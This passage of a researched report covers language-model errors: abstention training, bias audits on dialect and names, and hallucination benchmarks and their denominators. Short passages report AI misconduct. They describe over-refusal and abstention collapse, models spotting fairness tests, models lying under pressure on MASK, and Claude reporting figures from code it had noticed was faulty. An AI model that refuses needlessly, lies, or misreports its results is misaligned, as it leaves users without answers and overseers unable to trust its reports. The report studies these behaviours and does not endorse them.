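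Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on a benchmark called CRAG, giving it retrieved documents. Before training, it got 48.8% of the questions right and 43.5% wrong. After training with the three-way reward, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong. With a right-or-wrong reward, it got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and roughly halved the errors.

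*KARL* (2026) reports that the same fixed reward values can cause "abstention collapse" on short factual questions, where the model abstains nearly every time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can get stuck there. Early on, a model that is usually wrong can raise its reward quickly by abstaining. Once it abstains nearly every time, almost all its attempts earn the same reward, so it has little to learn from. Each update shrinks in proportion to the share of attempts in which the model does not abstain.

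They demonstrated this with a small network that had to cross a maze but could retreat to an easily reached safe square for partial credit. With a credit of 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. With 0.2, it made some progress and then stalled, and with 0.3 or more, it soon stopped attempting the maze.

Their solution, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

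where c is the credit for abstaining. The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training puts great weight on the few successes that remain. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model abstains in 15 of 16 attempts and succeeds in one. Under the ordinary reward, the success counts for 1 and each abstention for 0.4. Under the new formula, leaving out a small smoothing term, the success counts for 0.6/1 + 0.4/16 = 0.625 and each abstention for 0.4/16 = 0.025, a ratio of 25 to 1.

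The formula differs from the threshold rule on hard problems. If c is 0.8 and the model's answers to a problem are right 10% of the time, then under the rule the model should never answer, but the formula's value is highest when the model answers about 22% of the time.

In practice the method still produced cautious models. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on mathematics problems with instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction lowered the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and the share of right answers by only 3.1 points. Nearly all the change came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions.

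Caution can also help a model succeed. The same team trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines, and gave it half credit for surviving without finishing. The model finished 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. When only finishing earned a reward, it finished 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%, taking more risks towards the end, when a safe move could no longer earn anything.

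Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained Qwen3-14B with error penalties in four ways, three times each, and found no consistent gains on factual questions. Each run used only 504 questions, so the study is weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve. It does show that the right incentive is not enough, because the model must also learn to estimate its chance of being right.

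Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate component that learned which of the model's answers to show. On trivia questions, it showed 30.9% of the answers, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and the error rate among the answers shown fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, the component scored worse than showing no answers at all.

Other researchers adjust the credit a model gets for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit reduced errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) vary the credit during training based on the model's several attempts at each question. Their method preserved accuracy but beat fixed rewards on only 17 of 31 datasets.

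### Do people want "I don't know"?

One objection to these remedies is that people prefer answers to refusals. A developer whose assistant often abstains may lose users to a rival whose assistant guesses. The trial of the flattering GPT-4o update also suggests that users do not always reward accuracy. The experiments described here measured only right answers, errors and abstentions on test questions, so they cannot show how much abstention users would accept.

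Some training methods make models abstain far too often. Wei and colleagues tested an older approach that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to every training question it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. Without retrieved documents, this reduced the average error rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 61.4% to 11.3%, but right answers also fell by more than half, from 22.7% to 9.8%. The three-way reward reduced errors almost as much, to 12.9%, but kept right answers at 18.6%.

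Over-refusal is therefore partly a fault of the training method, and better methods can reduce it. But no method removes the tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer errors when a model is unsure. A single fixed penalty also does not suit every use. A novelist collecting plot ideas loses little from a wrong suggestion and may want a confidence threshold near zero, while a pharmacist checking a dose needs a high one.

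Stated thresholds and stated confidence both leave that choice to the person using the answer. In the training by Arora and colleagues, for example, a sentence at the end of the question sets how cautious the model should be. But someone still has to choose the setting, and the stakes may not be clear from the question alone.

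## Bias: errors that lean in one direction

When a prompt leaves something open, a language model fills the gap with whatever its training has made likely. The birthdays it invents are scattered over the year, but when it chooses the sex of a nurse in a story, its choices lean towards the one more common for nurses in the training text. Unlike in the car-wash question, where a strong association overrode the prompt, the prompt here doesn't specify the answer.

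### How a majority becomes a rule

Suppose 70% of the training sentences about people in a certain job use "she" and 30% use "he", and a model has learned these proportions exactly. If 100 users ask for a story about someone in that job, ordinary sampling produces about 70 stories about women. If the software always picks the most likely token, all 100 stories are about women, although the model's probabilities have not changed.

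Temperatures between these extremes give results in between. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities, which gives 0.49 for "she" and 0.09 for "he". After rescaling, the probability of "she" is 0.49/0.58, or 84%.

Software that always picks a model's most likely answer can exaggerate a small difference between applicants. Suppose a model gives "yes, interview" a probability of 51% for one applicant and 49% for another. The first gets an interview and the second does not. The same setting can also hide a larger difference, since probabilities of 90% and 70% both become "yes".

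*Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) measures this kind of amplification in diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a text out of order. It counts the questions on which a model's top answer has a probability of at most 70% but makes up at least 90% of the output.

A model's probabilities can also be more skewed than its training data. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that the pretrained version of OLMo 7B, an open model, under-represented women in various occupations even more than its training text did. Further training on example instructions reduced the effect. But models do not always amplify bias. *FinGPT* (2023) reports that when one of its Finnish models completed sentences such as "The name of the [job holder] was", the mix of men's and women's names broadly matched Finland's labour statistics.

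### Where the lean comes from

Some groups' writing is scarce in the training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews research on African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. By one estimate, it makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Developers' filters for toxic or low-quality text also remove a disproportionate share of the writing in African American English.

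Human labels and ratings can add to the bias. If raters tend to mark a dialect as rude or incorrect, a reward model trained on their ratings will give text in that dialect lower scores, and post-training will steer the assistant away from using it. Haq and Saldías cite a study in which reward models often gave higher scores to standard American English and were on average 4% less accurate on African American English.

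Post-training can suppress open prejudice while leaving less obvious associations in place. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that "black" is related to words such as "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", a task modelled on psychologists' tests of word association. Post-training reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but increased biased answers to the implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would score 50% on the implicit prompts.

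The researchers argue that the post-trained model processed "black" as a colour, so its training against racial stereotypes had no effect. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the implicit score was only 38.5%. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they replaced the internal activity for "black" and "white" with activity from a prompt that was clearly about race, which lowered the score from 97.3% to 71.2%.

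These results are good evidence that post-training works mainly where race is recognisable as the subject. But if the model treats "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with a revolver partly because guns are often black, so 91.4% probably overstates its prejudice against people. Psychologists also disagree about what such tests measure in humans, as *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

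Scarce data can also make a model less accurate for people who write in a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The models also labelled each tweet and its standard English translation as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed for between 15% and 53% of pairs. Imperfect translation explains some of this, but probably not much. Gemma 3's labels agreed for 84.9% of all pairs, and for only slightly more, 86.6%, of those whose translations seemed reliable.

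Models also have fewer documents to learn from in less-used languages, so more facts in those languages are likely to appear only once or not at all. A user's background can affect accuracy even when the question is in standard English. In an earlier study that Haq and Saldías describe, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered less accurately when a short biography presented the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

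### Changing one detail

The main test for bias is the name swap from the example of Anna and Mark, which also works with a dialect or a stated group. For yes-or-no decisions the result is a simple difference:

gap = P(yes | group A) − P(yes | group B)

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this test on 14 models, giving each one 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names, one common among white Americans and the other among Black Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. It treated both applicants the same in all other pairs, so the gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

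An average can hide differences that point in opposite directions. If a model scores one pair of texts 4 and 3 and another pair 3 and 4, the average difference is zero. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, therefore also use a counterfactual fairness gap, which ignores the direction:

CF gap = (1/N) × Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ′|

Here sᵢ and sᵢ′ are the scores for the two versions of text i, and N is the number of pairs. In the example the gap is 1. Random sampling also widens the gap, because absolute differences cannot cancel out. Researchers therefore need to know how much the scores vary when they repeat an identical prompt.

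The substitution test has several limits:

- A name can suggest income, education or citizenship as well as race, so a gap does not reveal which of these the model responded to.
- Equal outputs are not necessarily good ones. A model that rejects every applicant has a gap of zero.
- A gap shows that a detail made a difference, not whether it should have.
- Models often recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for. In 89% of cases the models described it as a test of fairness or bias.

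In that experiment the models ranked the four identical applications equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties need not reflect special care to appear fair. They also give little evidence of how the models would treat applicants with different records.

### Judgements based on dialect

The best-known dialect study is Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. It covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers took tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and paired them with standard versions ("I am so happy…"). They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various next words. The prompts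 never mentioned race. The strength of the association between a word x and the dialect is

average of log [ P(x | African American English text) / P(x | standard text) ]

If "lazy" is twice as likely after the dialect version, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69. If dialect makes no difference, the logarithm is zero.

The words that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans were all positive when researchers asked about them openly, but all negative when researchers tested the models with dialect. Training on human feedback had made the open stereotypes more favourable without significantly changing the hidden ones. Tests with other dialects and deliberately garbled text indicated that the effect was not a general bias against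 non-standard writing.

In the employment experiment, the models were less likely to match speakers of African American English with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist, and more likely to match them with jobs such as cook or guard. In the experiments on criminal cases, the only evidence about a defendant was one text. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

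These percentages show that dialect alone can shift a model's decision when it has little other information. They do not predict what a model would recommend in a real case, where a court would have witnesses and documents rather than just a tweet.

Researchers do not appear to have repeated the criminal-case experiments on current models. In Wu (2026), *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, 20 recent models acted as jurors and made 432,000 decisions about defendants of various backgrounds. Emotional statements could count against a defendant, and the political outlook Wu assigned to a juror strongly affected how severe the verdict was.

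The employment findings have held up better. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts in both dialects. On average, the share of "yes" answers was 77 percentage points lower for African American English when the question was whether the tone was professional, and 31 points lower when it was whether the writer was worth hiring. Every model answered "yes" less often for African American English on both questions.

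Sixteen of the 19 models also rated the dialect's writers as less intelligent. Conventions of formal writing would not explain that result, even if they might explain the models' answers about professional tone.

The size of the dialect bias depends on how the prompt presents the texts. Kondapally and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini score tweets for 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The differences between dialects were generally larger when a model scored the two versions of a tweet side by side. DeepSeek-V3's average difference, relative to the spread of the differences, grew by 52%. Naming the dialect in a side-by-side prompt often made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found less bias when race was mentioned openly. Kondapally's team then trained Llama to give both versions the same score, but this reduced the disparity on only about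 half of the traits.

Dialect does not always disadvantage the user. Haq and Saldías tested two small open models, which refused more requests when the user stated "I'm Black Male", but almost none when the request was in African American English. The models' answers to requests in dialect were also less sanitised, particularly on politics and religion.

### Names in hiring

Hiring is the area most often audited for bias, and employers already use software to screen applicants. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

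Their own results changed direction between older and newer models. In this selection, a positive figure favours white or male names and a negative one favours Black or female names:

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

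Neither gap for GPT-5.4 mini differs reliably from zero. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for the bias in the training data and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 is the only older model in the study, and the researchers did not test the cause.

Several other audits have had similar results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that nearly all of the 22 models tested favored women, in a study covering 70 professions. Törnberg found that all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, even though they gave lower ratings to African American English. Bias based on names is the easiest kind for outsiders to check, and Törnberg suggests that developers have therefore corrected it but not bias based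 on dialect.

More realistic prompts can produce larger gaps between groups. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added details such as a company's name, its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove the gap, but reducing the model's internal signals for race and gender brought it below 2.5%.

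An audit of salary estimates found the opposite gender bias. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models, including GPT-4o mini, estimate pay for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions a higher average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, the versions also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the original gap.

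Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They wanted to check a result from *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models distribute charitable aid. There, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by changing only the applicants' names.

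The researchers planned 36 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these would look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, and none met it. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant under that standard. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic difference in the rankings. To test the method, the researchers planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. It reliably detected large ones but not the smallest.

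This null result is the best evidence on how recent models respond to names alone. It comes from short prompts, mostly with reasoning switched off, so it does not rule out the gaps that appeared with realistic company details. It also concerns American names, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes mixed findings from India. One study there swapped names that signal gender, caste or region and found no significant effect, while another found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

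Taken together, the audits give little reason to expect a current model to reject applicants for having a Black or female name, but more reason to worry that it might reject those who write in a stigmatised dialect.

### What should the output match?

Calling an output biased means comparing it with a baseline, and the three main candidates are equal treatment, equal outcomes and faithfulness to real statistics. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, which 40 of the men and 30 of the women hold. Equal treatment means accepting everyone with a licence, or 40% of the men and 30% of the women. Equal outcomes means accepting the same share of each group, for example by turning away ten qualified men. Faithfulness to real statistics applies to what a model writes about groups. A faithful model would report the two licence rates as they are, and 57% of the licence-holders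 in its stories would be men.

Most fairness tests assume that groups should get the same output. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of these tests and found that a model blind to all group differences could score perfectly on 32. HELM, a prominent set, defines social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice". The Finnish model is biased by that standard because it matches the labour statistics. Its developers agree, and warn against using such models naively in hiring. Even an accurate figure for the proportion of women in an occupation is no reason to prefer or reject a particular applicant.

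A model that treats every difference between groups as a fault can make false statements. Wang and colleagues report that Claude wrongly described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women. In another of their examples, a synagogue may lawfully consider only Reform Jews for executive director, so a model that applies the usual rule against religious discrimination gets the law wrong. The most public case was in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of black Vikings and Asian Nazis that users had not asked for, and Google suspended the service.

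Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, proved that accuracy and even representation can conflict. Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as "men" and "women", and a model gives the correct one with frequency a. The highest possible score for evenness is

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

A model that is right half the time can score 1, the maximum. At 90% accuracy it can score no more than 0.47, and at 100% it must score 0.

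Accuracy and even treatment of groups suit different questions. Huang and colleagues think a model should give the true statistic when a user asks which group has the lower life expectancy. But it should favour no group when a user describes four shoppers by name, age, sex and race and asks which one probably stole something, because a fact about a group should not be generalised to an individual. The two aims conflict only if a developer demands both from the same answer. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers evidence that models can learn to separate them. Ten models gave better answers when they had to identify which group differences were relevant before making a decision.

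This answers the objection for questions with a factual or legal answer, including what Vikings looked like. The rule about individuals has exceptions, since a patient's sex can be relevant to a diagnosis. The reply doesn't cover open-ended prompts such as "The woman worked as…", which make up more than half of the tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed. Such prompts don't specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. For the hundred stories about a job in which 70% of workers are women, one developer might aim for 70 female characters and another for 50, but 100 would be too many by either standard.

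## How often current models are wrong, and how this is measured

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 is about 1%, 72% or 81%, depending on the test. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers on well-documented topics. It also reports 72% for GPT-5 on its own test, which checks a model's claims against the sources the model cites. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports 81% for GPT-5 on a test of difficult factual questions.

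All three figures can be correct, because the tests measure different things. Models make more errors on obscure questions than on familiar ones, and a model usually makes fewer errors with web search than without it. The graders, which are mostly language models, differ in how much evidence they read. Above all, evaluators divide the number of errors by different totals.

### The denominator

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, created a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources and discards any that are ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Models must answer without consulting outside sources and are told to abstain unless they are confident.

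A second model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model is not certain is an abstention. The published rate is then

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + abstained)

The denominator leaves out correct answers. The rate therefore shows how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, which is mainly a measure of how well it recognises its own ignorance. A reader who wants to know how many of all the questions it got wrong has to convert the figure:

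share of all questions answered wrongly = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly in April, the highest accuracy of any model at the time. Its hallucination rate was 86%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43% of questions, or about 37% of all questions.

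Anthropic runs the same test on its own models but instead publishes the share of each kind of answer. The figures below for the two Claude models are taken or calculated from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Model | Correct | Abstained or partially correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 6% | 37% | 37–39% | 86% |
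| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 26.5% | 36.1% | 49.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73.4% | 5.7% | 20.9% | 22.2% | 78.6% |

Mythos 5 gives the fewest wrong answers of the three, but its hallucination rate is far higher than Sonnet 5's. It answers so many questions correctly that only 26.6% remain in the rate's denominator, and it abstains on few of those. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 have very different hallucination rates, but when they attempt an answer, they are wrong about equally often.

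A model with little knowledge can still have a very low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

The company's main ranking uses a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the threshold rule with a penalty of 1. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in November 2025.

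The share of attempted answers that are wrong is usually the most useful figure for someone reading a model's answers. It does not measure how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use, because the test questions are deliberately hard and most assistants can search the web.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

FACTS, a set of four tests from Google, measures unfaithful output as well as factual error. In its Grounding test, the model receives a document and a request, such as to summarize it, and must answer using only the document. Other language models judge the answers, first rejecting any that do not address the request, then checking whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers.

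This test fails an otherwise accurate answer for one unsupported sentence, whereas a test that counts claims would record one error among many. The difference is large for long answers. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. A developer could therefore truthfully report a 2% error rate for a model that fails this test on a third of answers of this length.

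Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the scores of three models from late 2025. On Grounding, where models answer from a supplied document, GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. On the closed-book part, Gemini scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 30.6%. Supplying a document closed most of the gap between the models, but about three in ten answers from the best two still failed.

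An accuracy score does not separate errors from abstentions or from answers that miss the point of the request. Hacks/Hackers therefore goes too far when it concludes from Gemini's overall score of 68.8% that the model gets facts wrong roughly a third of the time. Similarly, Claude's score of 30.6% on closed-book questions does not mean that it stated a falsehood in the other 69.4%.

### Long conversations with web search

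HalluHard is closer to how professionals use an assistant. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research-paper questions are based on papers with 5 to 30 citations and half on papers with more than 1,000. After each of the first two answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation contains three answers. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

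The judge picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and said that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time, so a reader who checked only that it exists would have missed the error.

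Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead checks them for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist, and fails the whole answer if it finds one. The averages in this table therefore mix percentages of claims with percentages of answers.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
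|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, although Claude did slightly worse with search in programming, as GPT-5.2 did in law. Without search, a model has to cite from memory, and a true statement with the wrong citation still counts as a hallucination. Claude's 60% rate without search therefore doesn't mean that 60% of what it said was false.

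The errors that remain with search matter more, since most people now use assistants that have it. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Invented references are now fairly rare with search, and the typical error is a real source that does not contain what the model attributes to it.

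Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which Fan and colleagues think likely explains the gap between their error rates. If so, Claude's lower rate may reflect easier sources rather than more careful reading.

Mistakes also persist within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, because the model's earlier answers become part of its prompt. In programming, by contrast, error rates fell as the follow-up questions became narrower.

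More reasoning did not reliably reduce errors. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude's stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more claims, which creates more chances to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to make things up about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that the training data contains a little information about obscure items, just enough to lead a model to guess. A test that uses only invented names may therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

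The judge makes errors, so differences of a few percentage points between models on such a test are too small to rely on. Two postgraduates independently marked more than 120 claims from the research questions, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of those decisions. SAFE, an older grader that uses search snippets instead of full pages, agreed with them on 81.8%.

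### News and everyday questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how well chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Newspapers often repeated this figure as an error rate.

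Sourcing problems account for much of that 45%. About 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, while 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. The 20% figure is the better measure of how often the assistants got the news wrong, but it applies to the mid-2025 versions, which their makers have since replaced.

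Developers can also measure errors on the questions their users ask. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gives results for prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing on. About 5% of answers from GPT-5 with reasoning contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22% for the earlier o3. A language model did the grading here too, and OpenAI was assessing its own product.

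Of these figures, the 5% is the best guide to ordinary requests. It is a poor guide to difficult ones because an average over all traffic includes many questions that almost any model can answer. Someone asking what an obscure guideline recommends is more like the user in HalluHard.

### What has changed since 2025

Models have become much better at answering questions without looking anything up. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered about 49% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, based on its accuracy of 39% and hallucination rate of 81%. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers only about 12% wrongly, based on its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong). The true improvement is probably larger, because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

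A change in grading is unlikely to explain the gain. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the answers, along with the graders of two other tests, but most models' scores on its overall index moved by less than a point. Developers also don't seem to have trained their models on the published questions, since scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

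Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors mainly because it knows more. When it lacks the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium reasoning) and Gemini 4 Argon (at high reasoning) both have hallucination rates of 4%, so they cannot be wrong on more than about 4% of all questions. However, they answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Only Fable 5.2 has a net score above 64, so each Gemini model must leave at least a third of the questions without a correct answer.

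OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the earlier version of the leaderboard with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The top three entries on the new version are all Claude Fable 5.2 with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is not among them.

Newer models sometimes abstain less than their predecessors. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score. By contrast, 26.5% of Sonnet 5's answers were wrong, compared with 35.0% for Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 also had the lowest share of correct answers among the seven Claude models that Anthropic compared. Anthropic had flagged a problem in the second half of Sonnet 5's training, which may have affected both results.

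Models have also become less likely to lie. On the public questions of MASK, the test that gives a model a reason to misstate a fact, Sonnet 5 lied in 3.1% of cases, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5 lied in 8.6% of cases, despite its much better factual score. Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to say something false that it judges nearly harmless.

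Models show less sign of progress in reporting evidence accurately. The HalluHard results are for models from late 2025, so they may overstate the problem in current ones, but a newer test found a related fault. Anthropic gave Claude data analysis tasks in which some of the code mishandled faulty measurements, for example by recording them as zero instead of leaving them out. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Opus 4.8. When Claude failed, it had usually noticed the questionable code but reported the resulting numbers anyway. Neither a test of factual recall nor a reader who saw only the final figures would detect this kind of error.

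## Retrieval, consistency checks and human review

Several checks can catch errors in a model's answer before someone acts on it. Retrieval comes first because it changes what the model writes. Software can then compare several answers to the same question, inspect the model's internal activity or consult a second model, and the reader makes the final check. Because these checks catch different errors, an answer can pass most of them and still be false.

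### From query to cited answer

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The assistant writes a search query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The software opens some of them and puts passages or summaries into the prompt. The model then writes an answer from this material and adds links to its sources. This can go wrong in four places:

- The search finds nothing relevant. The model must then abstain or answer from its own parameters, as if it had no search at all.
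- The search finds a bad source. If a travel blog has the wrong year, the model can summarise the blog faithfully and still mislead the user. Google's AI Overview about microscopic bees was an error of this kind.
- The model misreads a good source. Work on the bridge began in 1931 and it opened in 1934, but the answer gives 1931.
- The citation does not support the claim. The answer correctly gives 1934, but the link leads to a page that never mentions the opening.

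Retrieval still helps on balance. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that retrieval reduces hallucinations by 30–50%. The range is rough because the studies measured different things and the reviewers rated only 11 of them as high quality. Retrieval was less effective for rare conditions, for which relevant documents are harder to find.

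### Does the link work, and does it support the claim?

The easiest fault to detect is a link to a page that does not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten systems, mostly from 2025, gave in answer to research questions. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3% to 13% of links were invented. Some of these links may once have worked, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

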